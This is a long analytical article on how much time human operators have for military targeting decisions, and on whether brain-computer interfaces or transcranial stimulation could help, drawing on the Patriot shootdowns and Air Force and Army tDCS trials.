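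Weapons that fire at the last moment leave operators far less time. Schwarz writes in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that Phalanx and SeaRAM, a launcher that fires small missiles at incoming ones, complete their missions within a few seconds. She thinks it is very difficult for an operator to exercise control in that time. Bode (2025) writes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a person on the loop may be left with a "time-restricted veto".

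For people who approve target lists, the difficulty is the number of decisions. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps wanted to make 1,000 good decisions an hour choosing or dismissing targets, with help from the Pentagon's Maven software. One person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. If 20 people, roughly the number in the corps's targeting cell, shared the work, they could spend 72 seconds on each.

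In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, a program that they said Israeli forces had used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. Their anonymous intelligence sources said it had marked as many as 37,000 people and was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One source said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military replied that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't inspect the system to determine which account is right.

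If the sources were right, the shortage of time was largely a choice. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or one working day for 26 people. Spending 20 minutes on each name takes about 12,300 hours, or a little over two weeks for 100 officers. Some targets would move in the meantime, and officers are scarce. Bode notes that Britain and Japan struggle to recruit and keep military staff. But a commander who wants better checks can often get them by using more people and more days, an option the captain of the ship does not have.

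Network attacks can spread faster than people can respond. The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself across the internet in January 2003, doubled the number of infected computers about every 8.5 seconds in its first minute, according to David Moore and colleagues in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). At that rate, the number would have grown about fivefold while a defender took 20 seconds to decide whether to block the worm.

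Slammer followed fixed instructions, whereas newer attacks use software that chooses its own next step. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude software to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the software did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, sending thousands of requests, often several a second. People stepped in at four to six important points in each campaign. Some security researchers doubted that the attack was so autonomous. Even on Anthropic's account, though, the attackers decided when to move from one stage to the next. They didn't need unusual speed for this, and they didn't try to follow each request. Defenders can similarly authorise software beforehand to block certain kinds of traffic, then review its choices at a pace they can manage.

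### Perceiving, understanding, choosing and moving

Augmentation can save time only on the parts of a decision that it affects. In the model that Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell gave engineers in *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction* (1983), a typical person takes about 100 milliseconds to perceive something, 70 for each simple mental step and 70 to make a small movement. Pressing a button when a symbol appears therefore takes about 240 milliseconds. Pressing it only if the symbol is a consonant takes about 450, because that requires three more mental steps. The movement takes 70 milliseconds in both cases, so its share of the total time falls from 29 per cent to 16 per cent.

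The pilot's check of a possible airliner is much harder than spotting a consonant. Suppose, as before, that the check takes 20 seconds, now divided as in the table. The times are invented, but the proportions seem reasonable for a task that requires her to compare several facts.

| Part | What the pilot does | Time | What might shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Notices the proposal and reads it | 3 s | A stimulant or brain stimulation, if she is tired or inattentive; an interface that sends information into the brain, if engineers can build one |
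| Understanding | Works out what the object is and who is near it | 12 s | A stimulant, if she is tired; possibly stimulation; better displays and software |
| Choosing | Weighs the evidence and the likely harm | 4 s | The same drugs and stimulation, at the risk of a hastier choice |
| Moving | Presses the control | 1 s | An interface that reads her command |

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much time a task takes when one part of it is sped up. If that part takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and a tool makes it *k* times as fast, the whole task takes 1 − *p* + *p*/*k* of its former time. For the pilot's movement, *p* is 0.05, so an interface that removed the movement would still leave her with 19 seconds of work. A tool that made her understanding only 1.1 times as fast would save 1.1 seconds, slightly more than the 1 second saved by removing the movement. An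 air force that wanted quicker checks would do better to look for small improvements in understanding than for large ones in movement.

Faster responses can also come from skipping part of the task. Higashino and Wakamiya (2025), in *Revisiting the Model Human Processor*, recorded the brain activity of ten young adults who pressed a button for certain letters. They looked for the P300, a brain wave that usually peaks 300 milliseconds or more after a person sees something and is associated with evaluating it. Some correct answers came without a detectable P300. Those answers were significantly faster than the others, and the brain activity that accompanied them resembled that of wrong answers. The researchers concluded that people have both a deliberate and an automatic route from perception to action.

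The experiment was small and exploratory, and a weak P300 is easy to lose in the electrical noise of a single trial. But the idea of two routes is familiar from research on judgement, and it matters for how an air force would test an augmented pilot. If she approves targets faster after taking a drug, she may be thinking faster, or she may have stopped evaluating them. Testers can't tell which from her average reaction time, or from her accuracy if nearly all the proposals in the test are sound. Automatic approval would be correct for those proposals, but it would also let through a mistaken proposal to attack an airliner.

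### An eighth of a second at the wheel

Some cars already prepare for an emergency stop when their sensors detect a likely crash, then brake fully once the driver touches the pedal. In *EEG potentials predict upcoming emergency brakings during simulated driving*, Haufe and colleagues (2011) investigated whether a car could detect the driver's intention to brake before their foot reached the pedal.

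*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a later review, describes the set-up. Eighteen people drove a simulator at 100 kilometres an hour, 20 metres behind another car, in three blocks of 45 minutes. At random intervals of 20 to 40 seconds, the car in front braked sharply and the driver had to brake at once to avoid hitting it. Electrodes recorded brain activity at 64 places on the scalp and muscle activity in the right leg.

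A simulated braking system that used both kinds of signal detected emergency braking 130 milliseconds earlier than one that relied on the pedals. At the speed driven, this would shorten the stopping distance by 3.66 metres, a useful gain because the drivers were only 0.72 seconds behind the car in front. *EEG-based emergency braking intention detection during simulated driving* reports that Haufe and colleagues later repeated the experiment in a real car on a closed test road and got similar results.

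The 130-millisecond saving comes from brain and muscle signals together, though later writers often attribute it to brain signals alone. The brain signals gave the earliest warning, but the muscle signals also came before the pedal press and were just as accurate, so a sensor on the leg can provide part of the saving.

Some researchers claim much more. Nguyen and Chung (2019), in *Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving*, reported that an eight-channel headset detected the intention to brake about 600 milliseconds before ten drivers acted on it, with 91 per cent accuracy. Drivers often take about a second to make an emergency stop after seeing danger, so a detector that early would be picking up the brain's response to the brake lights while the driver was still reacting. Detecting that response is useful in a car, where the right action is nearly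 always to brake. When the pilot sees a proposed target, the right response might be to refuse it, and a system that acted on her first reaction would skip the checking, as Noll warned.

A saving of 130 milliseconds can now be compared with the deadlines above:

| Deadline | Time | Share saved |
|---|---|---|
| Missile at 1,000 m/s, first seen at 30 km (illustrative) | 30 s | 0.4% |
| The same missile, first seen at 1 km (illustrative) | 1 s | 13% |
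| One decision, if 20 people make 1,000 an hour | 72 s | 0.2% |
| The check that one source described in Gaza | 20 s | 0.7% |
| Time in which Slammer doubled | 8.5 s | 1.5% |

The interface would save a large percentage of the available time only for the missile at one kilometre. At that distance the crew has no time to judge anything, so the interface would only help them press a button for a response that should already have been automated. At 30 kilometres the crew might have time to judge, but the interface would add almost none. The saving is no more important over a longer list, since it would come to about 80 minutes of the 206 hours needed for all 37,000 names.

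Moving the radar to a helicopter would help the ship far more. From 400 metres up, the horizon for the same missile is about 92 kilometres away, so a good enough radar could give the crew 62 more seconds. That is more than 400 times the saving from reading the brain, and the crew would get the extra time in the part of the decision where they need it.

These calculations assume an interface only speeds up the movement. Its supporters hope for much larger gains because they think the mind can work much faster than the hands and eyes allow.

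### Ten bits a second

Elon Musk has given this hope as a reason for founding Neuralink, which makes brain implants. He says people have a "bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow to keep up with AI. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reply that people's fingers are about as fast as their thinking. They estimate that deliberate human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

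The simplest example is a typist. A very good one types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character of English carries only about one bit of information, because a reader could often guess it from the letters before, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Variations in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

Because typing depends on finger movement, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate thinking from movement. In one contest, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. Players spend roughly as long studying the cube as turning it, but turning should take much longer if slow hands were the main obstacle.

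The figure is rough. Zheng and Meister's own table runs from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Even 50 is tiny compared with the around one billion bits a second that the eyes take in. The slow step comes after information enters the nervous system, when the brain has to select the little that matters. This weakens the case for the proposal to send a drone's report straight into the pilot's brain, because her eyes already deliver far more than she can use.

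People also make decisions largely one at a time. Zheng and Meister cite experiments in which people given two competing tasks have to delay the second, and research showing that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A pilot with five proposals on her screen has to consider them in turn, and a higher-bandwidth connection to her brain would not obviously let her judge two at once.

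Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the research, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a "vastly higher" rate, he said, although he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, calculates that the body can express about 465 bits a second through posture alone, based on 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, sampled ten times a second. Zheng and Meister's figure for the mind is much lower, and the company concludes that this contrast seems to undermine the idea of a fast mind held back by a slow body.

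That calculation overstates the total because it treats every joint as an independent choice, and a walking person doesn't choose the angle of each knee. Sauerbrei's objection is still fair for some military tasks. An interface might help a pilot steer an aircraft by drawing on skills she exercises without thinking. But approving a target is a conscious task, so Sauerbrei's concession covers it.

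A better objection is that nobody has measured the mind's speed except through the body. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster internal stream of plans might exist and calls its size an open question. But he expects diminishing returns from wider interfaces, because the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain pace, and more electrodes would not make a person form intentions any faster. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist quoted in Scientific American, goes further and suggests that "no amount of neural engineering" may get round this limit.

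Jiang also distinguishes what an interface can detect from what a person means. The brain prepares actions that it later cancels, and activates words that the person never intends to say. An interface that reads more brain activity would pick up more of these. Either the pilot confirms which signals represent her decision, which takes time, or the system guesses. Good guesses can save effort, as when a phone completes a word, but the phone's user can still delete a wrong word.

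Current brain interfaces are mostly slower than the body. Zheng and Meister estimate that one implant decoded imagined handwriting at 1.5 bits a second. Another decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits a second by the same calculation. In May 2024 Neuralink reported that its first human user had reached 8 bits a second when moving a cursor, compared with about 10 for its engineers using a mouse. These results are remarkable for people who can't use their hands, but they would be no improvement for a pilot who can.

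Devices that need no surgery do much worse. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports rates of 0.32 to 0.47 bits a second for one such device and 4.78 to 6.37 for a mouse. Scores from different tests aren't strictly comparable, which is why a mouse gets 5 bits a second in one and 10 in another, but both sets of rates here come from the same test.

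The pilot hardly needs a faster way to answer. If she approves or refuses one target every two seconds, she sends at most half a bit a second, about a tenth of what she could send with a computer mouse. Her answer is one bit whether she glanced at the target or took an hour of legal advice, so an air force can't use Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits a second to work out how long a decision should take. At that rate, a yes or no would take a tenth of a second, but nobody could tell an airliner from a bomber that fast unless the evidence was already plain.

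### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control cites the two friendly aircraft that American Patriot batteries shot down during the invasion of Iraq as a warning against giving operators only seconds to veto an attack. According to the British inquiry into one of the shootings, the Patriot crew had rather longer than that.

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars, apparently flying at the battery. The battery's crew sent the aircraft an electronic identification request and got no answer. They fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

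In findings published in 2004, the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry said the crew had about one minute to decide and lacked much of the information they needed. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery lacked the codes for one of the identification signals, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily compare their picture with anyone else's. The computer's criteria for recognising a radar-seeking missile were also too broad for the threat in Iraq. The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had little training in spotting false alarms.

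Saving 130 milliseconds would have given the crew 0.2 per cent more time. It might also have done harm by sending their decision to the launcher sooner. The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how Patriot computers displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Officers at the battalion's headquarters weren't sure what they were seeing, and ordered the battery to ready its launchers in case they needed them. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The officers had time to give an order, but didn't realise it would make the battery fire.

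Between the two shootings, on 24 March, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at what turned out to be a Patriot battery, after his cockpit warned him that a radar had locked on to his aircraft. The missile damaged the battery's radar but hurt nobody. Like the Patriot crews, he had acted quickly on mistaken information from a machine.

In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that crews operated the system in a largely automatic way and had learned to trust its software. That made sense against a heavy missile attack but was dangerous in a sky with thousands of friendly flights and only a few Iraqi missiles.

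Time mattered in the Tornado case, since a crew with five minutes could have called another unit. But the crew could have made better use of the minute they had with working identification codes, a data link and practice at recognising false alarms, and faster thinking would not have supplied the missing codes. Schwarz quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people may be able to stop a machine and still lack the information to know that they should.

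Augmentation might help such a crew more modestly, by keeping operators attentive. They may watch a screen for hours before anything happens, and a tired operator can miss the early part of a track, which would have shown where the aircraft came from. If a drug or a weak electrical current kept her alert, she would already understand some of the situation when the minute began.

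## US Air Force trials of brain stimulation for vigilance and multitasking

The US Air Force's research laboratory has been looking since 2008 for ways to improve people's thinking by stimulating the nervous system from outside the body, according to McIntire (2026), in *Optimizing Cognitive Performance in the Operational Environment with Neuromodulation*. Between 2014 and 2016, its researchers and contractors published four trials of transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) relevant to people who supervise machines. Two tested whether a weak current keeps rested people alert at a screen, one compared the current with caffeine in people who had been awake all night, and one tested it on people doing four tasks at once.

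### Why watching a machine is hard

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why Royal Air Force radar operators were missing German submarines. He imitated their task with a hand that moved round a blank clock face in small steps and occasionally jumped two steps. Volunteers had to report the double jumps, and they missed more of them as the session went on. Psychologists use the term *vigilance decrement* for this tendency to notice fewer rare events, and respond to them more slowly, the longer one watches.

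Automation creates more of this kind of work. *Neuroergonomics*, a review of research on the brain at work, notes that automation often lightens an operator's load but can also add to it, because somebody has to monitor the automation. Once a computer classifies every aircraft on a Patriot crew's screen, the crew's remaining job is to notice its rare mistakes. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a study of air traffic controllers, treats lost vigilance as the main cause of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people lose track of what an automated system is doing. This can happen even to a sailor who counts as "on the loop" under the navy's rules.

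Researchers have two main explanations for the decrement. The older one is that people become bored and drowsy, so their general arousal falls. The newer one is that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than the brain can restore it. Some of the evidence for the newer one comes from ultrasound measurements of blood flow in the brain. *Neuroergonomics* reports that as detection gets worse, blood flow slows in people who are actively looking for the signal. It doesn't slow in people who merely look at the same display, although they should be at least as bored.

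The two explanations also predict different mistakes. Suppose an operator catches 80 per cent of real targets and wrongly reports 10 per cent of harmless objects. After a coffee, she catches 90 per cent but wrongly reports 20 per cent. Psychologists measure how well a person can tell the two apart as *d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms), where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Her *d′* is 2.12 both before and after the coffee, so she has only become more willing to say "target". If she had caught 90 per cent with false alarms still at 10 per cent, her *d′* would have risen to 2.56. An air force would want a rise in *d′*, because a pilot who only says "target" more often will also approve more attacks on harmless objects such as airliners.

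### What the current is thought to do

A tDCS device is a small battery-powered box that passes a current of one or two milliamps between two electrodes. The current enters the head at the anode and leaves the body at the cathode. A brain cell fires when the voltage across its outer membrane reaches a threshold. Nelson, McKinley and colleagues (2015), in *Augmenting Visual Search Performance with Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS)*, explain that the current is too weak to make a cell fire by itself. Under the anode, the current moves the voltage slightly towards the threshold, so the cell fires more readily when its usual signals arrive, and under the cathode it should do the opposite.

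This account works best for the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2012 analysis of earlier experiments on thinking, which found that reversing the current rarely reversed its effect. In *Military applications of transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) for enhanced multitasking performance*, Nadler, Taylor and colleagues (2025) add that results depend on the position of the electrodes, the strength and timing of the current, and the anatomy and state of the person's brain.

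In three of the four trials, the Air Force researchers targeted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area behind the upper forehead that helps people pay attention, plan and hold information in mind. After the first trial, they moved the second electrode from the head to the arm or shoulder. This change stopped the electrode from affecting another part of the brain, and they hoped it would also send more of the current through deeper tissue.

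*The Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) on Multitasking Throughput Capacity* (Nelson, McKinley and colleagues, 2016) suggests that the current, if it works, may do so for a different reason, by stimulating a nerve in the skin of the forehead. That nerve can influence the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem that regulates wakefulness. The explanation matters to engineers because a device that only has to reach a nerve in the skin could be much simpler.

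People who wear electrodes and expect to do better may try harder, so each trial had a placebo condition called *sham stimulation*. In the visual-search trial, the device took 15 seconds to reach full strength, stayed there for 30 seconds and switched off over another 15. Volunteers felt the usual initial tingling, then received nothing for the rest of the half-hour. The researchers entered a code that started either the real or the sham programme, so they did not know which a volunteer was getting. Neither the visual-search paper nor the multitasking paper reports asking volunteers afterwards which they thought they had received. The omission matters more in the visual-search trial, because the same people received real and sham stimulation on different days and could compare how they felt.

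### Rested people at a screen

*Enhancing vigilance in operators with prefrontal cortex transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS)* (Nelson et al., 2014) reports the first trial, in which 19 people watched a simulated air traffic control display for 40 minutes and looked for infrequent critical signals. The researchers placed electrodes over both sides of the prefrontal cortex and ran the current for ten minutes, early in the session for some people and late for others. They also measured how fast blood flowed through each half of the brain and how much oxygen it carried.

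With sham stimulation, the volunteers detected fewer signals, reacted more slowly, and had slower blood flow as time passed. With real stimulation, they detected significantly more signals, their blood flow slowed less, and their blood oxygen rose more. The size of the benefit depended on the timing and direction of the current.

A 2019 review, *Modulating Applied Task Performance via Transcranial Electrical Stimulation*, reports that false alarms fell when the anode was on the left, but Nelson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that false alarms had not changed significantly. Neither reported a rise, which suggests that the volunteers were noticing more and not just reporting more. The blood-flow readings make the result more convincing because they don't depend on button presses, but they can't rule out a placebo effect, since a volunteer who tried harder might show the same change.

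The researchers used a different screen task in 2015. They paid 12 active-duty military volunteers, aged 24 to 42, 20 dollars an hour. One withdrew, although the statistical tables still list 12. Each image showed 80 blue circles and 80 red squares, and a quarter of the images also contained one red circle. Volunteers had seven seconds to press one key if they saw the red circle and another if they didn't. They did this for half an hour on each of three days, with one electrode over the left frontal eye field, an area that helps direct the eyes during a search, and the other on the opposite arm. In random order, they received two milliamps with the head electrode as the anode, two milliamps with it as the cathode, and sham stimulation.

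| Condition | Accuracy, minutes 0–10 | Minutes 10–20 | Minutes 20–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | 83.9% | 78.0% | 77.4% |
| Anode on the head | 79.9% | 87.0% | 80.1% |
| Cathode on the head | 82.4% | 82.7% | 80.1% |

Accuracy fell by 6.5 points over the half-hour with sham stimulation but hardly changed with the anode. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the current prevented the vigilance decrement, and they say in their summary that both directions of current significantly improved accuracy. The second claim is stronger than their figures support. Averaged over the half-hour, people scored 82.3 per cent with the anode and 79.7 with the sham, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy with the cathode did not differ significantly from accuracy with the sham in any period.

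The only significant difference between conditions was the nine-point advantage of the anode over the sham in the middle ten minutes. A new image appeared every 8.5 seconds, so a volunteer saw about 18 red circles in that time and found one or two more of them with the current. The researchers made nine such comparisons without correcting for the number. The usual correction would require a p-value below about 0.006, and theirs was 0.016. They did have some reason to expect a temporary improvement, because the watch-keeping trial had also found one that disappeared in the following ten minutes.

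The claim that the current prevented a decline has a further weakness. People started four points lower on the days they received the anodal current than on the sham days, so they may have held steady because their scores had less room to drop. The researchers recognised this and advised that future trials measure each person's performance before switching on the current, as they had done in the first trial. They found no effect on reaction time, possibly because everyone had the same seven seconds to answer.

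### People awake all night

Tired operators might gain more, because they have more lost performance to recover. McIntire, McKinley and colleagues (2014), in *A Comparison of the Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation and Caffeine*, kept 30 people awake for 30 hours and divided them into three groups of ten. One group received two milliamps over the prefrontal cortex for half an hour and placebo gum, another received sham stimulation and caffeine gum, and the third received sham stimulation and placebo gum. Because everyone wore electrodes and chewed gum, nobody could identify their group from the equipment.

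The volunteers chewed the caffeine or placebo gum at 3.15 a.m. and had the real or sham current at 4 a.m. At intervals from 2 a.m. they spent half an hour on a version of Mackworth's clock test. At 4 a.m. and 8 a.m., the change from each person's 2 a.m. score was significantly better in the stimulated group than in both other groups. The stimulated volunteers also reported less fatigue and drowsiness and better moods. Caffeine and the current produced similar gains on two other tests, of short-term memory and reaction time.

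The press simplified these results. NDTV's *Half an hour of brain stimulation on sleep-deprived military staff* said in its full headline that the current had improved performance "twice as much as caffeine". The figures behind this came from McKinley, who told a scientific meeting that stimulated people scored about 60 per cent on the vigilance test at 8 a.m. and the others about 30, according to the Oxford Martin School. By that hour the caffeine group was doing no better than the placebo group, so the stimulated group had twice the caffeine group's score, not twice its improvement. The headline also left out the two tests on which caffeine did equally well. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coffee is so yesterday* described several dozen volunteers fitted with electrodes and compared with caffeine users, but only ten people in this trial received the current.

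The gap between 60 and 30 per cent is still large for a study of this kind, and would matter to any commander with a tired crew. But each half-hour test contained only 12 signals, so the difference was about seven signals caught instead of four. A single dose of caffeine also loses much of its effect within about two hours, and the 8 a.m. test came nearly five hours after the gum, by which time a real crew would have had another coffee. Caffeine did not significantly outperform the placebo on the clock test even at 4 a.m., so the test may have been too coarse, or the groups too small, to detect a moderate benefit.

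The laboratory later re-examined the data by dividing each half-hour session into thirds, and found that the current had not stopped the vigilance decrement within a session. All three groups got worse at similar rates, though the stimulated people began each session at a higher level. Each third contained only four signals, so the analysis could have missed a modest difference. If the analysis is right, a sleepy operator who has received the current would still need regular breaks, and might benefit more from them.

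Nelson and colleagues claimed in 2016 that the effect lasted about six hours, three times as long as caffeine's. But the re-analysis left out the 10 a.m. test, six hours after stimulation, because people's body clocks were already improving their performance by then. The difference at 8 a.m. is better evidence and supports a benefit of about four hours.

### Four tasks at once

The 2016 trial comes closest to the problem of the pilot and her five drones, because it measured how much people could handle before they were overloaded. Nelson and colleagues recruited 16 men and four women at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. They used the Air Force's version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer test that NASA developed to study people doing several things at once. The screen has four parts:

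- *System monitoring.* Press a key when a light changes or a dial drifts away from its usual position.
- *Communication.* Listen for a spoken instruction and set the named radio channel to the right frequency.
- *Targeting.* Use a joystick to keep a wandering cursor inside a circle.
- *Resource management.* Turn tanks on and off to keep a fluid between two lines.

Every volunteer practised the test for 36 minutes on the first day without stimulation. On the second day they repeated it while ten of them received two milliamps of current over the left prefrontal cortex for half an hour and ten received the sham. The test became busier every four minutes.

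The researchers scored the volunteers in bits per second, using a mathematical model that assigns an amount of information to the events on the screen. The *input* is the information the events present, the *output* is the part to which the person responds correctly, and *throughput* is output divided by input. If the screen presents 2 bits a second and a volunteer responds correctly to 1.3 of them, her throughput is 1.3 ÷ 2, or 65 per cent. These scores can't be compared with Zheng and Meister's estimate that people think at 10 bits a second, because the scores depend on how much information the model assigns to a light or a dial.

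| Input (bits/s) | Sham output (throughput) | Stimulated output (throughput) | Extra output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.46 (76%) | 0.54 (89%) | 18% |
| 1.0 | 0.68 (66%) | 0.85 (83%) | 26% |
| 1.4 | 0.83 (58%) | 1.05 (74%) | 27% |
| 2.0 | 1.04 (52%) | 1.29 (64%) | 24% |
| 2.2 | 1.03 (47%) | 1.28 (58%) | 24% |

Both groups stopped improving at about 2 bits a second. The current seems to have raised the limit from about 1.0 to about 1.3, but did not remove it. A later review, *Current Status, Challenges, and Possible Solutions of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interface*, reports that the stimulated volunteers performed about 30 per cent better. Dividing the rounded limits gives that figure, but the unrounded limits give 24 per cent.

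The effect is very large by the standards of psychology, where researchers often call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between groups large. Here the groups differed by between 1.4 and 2.8 standard deviations at every level of input. The main comparison would still be statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, unlike the one in the visual-search trial.

However, the groups already differed by 13 percentage points in the first four minutes, when the test was easiest. Nelson and colleagues take this as a sign that the current works almost at once, but the stimulated group could also have had better multitaskers by chance. Practice scores from the first day could help settle this, but the published analysis compares the groups only on the second day. Scores in the sham group were also far more spread out at the easy levels, so two or three weak performers among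 its ten members may have pulled down the average. The researchers call the results exploratory and recommend larger trials.

The trials also did not study pilots, although International Business Times ran the headline "US military using brain-zapping technology to boost mind power of its fighter pilots". The only requirements for volunteers were basic computer skills, good health and no previous experience of the test.

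### What the gain would mean for the pilot

Suppose each of the pilot's drones produced 0.4 bits a second of routine events on this scale, so that five drones produced 2. She would deal with 52 per cent of them without the current and 64 per cent with it. To reach about the same percentage without stimulation, she would have to give up half her drones, because the sham group managed 66 per cent at 1 bit a second. On these figures, half an hour of current looks valuable, although she would still mishandle or miss more than a third of what the drones sent her. As with time saved by an interface, a commander might instead use the gain to add almost one drone for every four she already had.

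The improvement was uneven across the four tasks. At 2 bits a second, half of it came from the lights and dials, where the stimulated group's output was 50 per cent higher. About a third came from the radio instructions, but that difference was not statistically significant. Targeting and resource management contributed very little at that rate, although the current did seem to help with resource management when the test was less busy. Nelson and colleagues infer that the stimulation mainly improves attention.

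Better attention would help the pilot notice that a drone had sent a proposal, which takes about three seconds of her twenty-second check. Nothing in the test resembles the twelve seconds she spends identifying the object, because a light that changes always requires the same key. Engineers would probably automate a task that simple. The trial's results also include correct responses but no separate count of mistaken or unnecessary ones, so they don't show whether stimulated people became more accurate or only more active.

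### Longer shifts and real work

In June 2016 the Air Force told Inside Defense that tDCS was safe and that its benefits for learning and attention had appeared repeatedly and seemed "very robust" (Giangreco, 2016, *Air Force scientist says service exploring transcranial direct current stimulation*). It added that tDCS needed more testing on tasks and in conditions like those of real operations.

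The four trials could not provide such testing. Their screen sessions lasted 30 to 40 minutes, while a watch on a warship lasts hours, and mistakes had no consequences. In the two trials that describe their schedules most fully, nobody received the anodal current twice, so those trials did not test the effects of using it on every shift. The same small group of researchers ran all four trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate laboratories would be. Other teams have had mixed results. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, lists several studies in which tDCS improved vigilance and a substantial number in which it had no effect.

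The laboratory has since moved towards stimulating the vagus nerve. McIntire's slides from August 2026 say it "historically found" that tDCS improved vigilance, learning, multitasking and resistance to fatigue, but most of the slides concern a hand-held device that stimulates the vagus nerve through the skin of the neck. Air traffic control trainees hold it there for four minutes before class and again at lunch. Those who received real stimulation reported feeling more energetic and less stressed, but the researchers did not yet have enough instructors' assessments to tell whether they had learned the job better. Army researchers have also tested tDCS on aviators in a Black Hawk helicopter simulator.

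## Whether the stimulation results carry over to pilots and real duties

As helicopters become more automated, their pilots spend less time flying and more time monitoring the automation. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory in Alabama tested whether tDCS could keep such pilots attentive and whether it would make soldiers worse at anything else.

### Army pilots in a simulator

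Feltman and Kelley (2024), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation and Aviator Performance During Simulated Flight*, tested 22 male Army pilots in a full-motion Black Hawk simulator. The pilots had slept for at least six hours and had no caffeine for 16 hours. Each made two flights of about 90 minutes, one with real stimulation and one with sham, in random order. The real stimulation delivered two milliamps for a total of 20 minutes through an electrode over the right posterior parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the head that helps direct and maintain attention. Ten pilots received all 20 minutes while starting up the helicopter. The other twelve received ten minutes half an hour into the flight and another ten after an hour.

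The researchers wanted a dull flight, so they chose a familiar route and good weather, and told the research pilot in the next seat not to chat. To measure attention, they mounted a tablet showing one green square and one colourless square in the cockpit. The pilot had ten seconds to touch the green square if it lost its colour, or the colourless one if it turned red. He also heard radio calls, a third of which were for his aircraft and had to be answered. About 40 minutes into the flight, he had to press a button to acknowledge an alert that the two engines were producing unequal power. At the end he flew unexpectedly into cloud and had to replan his landing.

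Pilots who received the real current in flight kept closer to the correct angle of descent on their final approach than they did with the sham. Their average error was 0.05 of a "dot", the unit marked on the instrument, compared with 0.17 on their sham flights. A dot is 1.25 degrees, so the improvement was about 0.15 of a degree. The current didn't significantly improve the other measures, which were how well they stayed in line with the runway and held their altitude, speed and heading earlier in the flight. Pilots who received it before take-off did no better on any measure.

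The attention tasks showed no benefit either. Pilots took about 1.7 seconds to respond to the tablet with or without the current. The engine alert is the closest match to the pilot and her drones, because pilots had to notice an unexpected message from a machine during a quiet spell. The group stimulated in flight took an average of 207 seconds to switch off the alert with the current and 215 without. Some may have seen it sooner and dealt with the engines first, but there is no sign that the current helped.

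Feltman and Kelley suggest that the current helps people find extra mental resources when their workload suddenly rises, and so would make little difference during the easy part of a flight. This is possible, but they had made that part easy to test vigilance and had predicted a general improvement. Chance is a simpler explanation. They recorded 13 measures in each of two groups, which gives 26 comparisons between real and sham stimulation, and they report no correction for multiple comparisons. If the current had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95^26, or about 74 per cent.

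The trial was better designed than this might suggest. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and analyses, and correctly predicted that stimulation would work better during flight than before it. A placebo effect is unlikely, because only 32 per cent of the pilots thought they had received the current on the day they did, while about half thought so on the day of the sham. The researchers did know which day was which. Nobody had published a test of tDCS in a moving simulator, so they wanted to monitor the device for safety.

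Feltman and Kelley write that the effects of tDCS don't seem to last beyond an hour, much less than the Air Force's researchers have claimed. If the benefit is real, a pilot would therefore need electrodes in her helmet, which Feltman and Kelley consider impractical at present. They suggest that drone operators and air traffic controllers would be easier to equip because they sit at desks. Ten of the 22 pilots said they would use tDCS on operations if the military offered it, and nine were undecided.

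### What soldiers might lose

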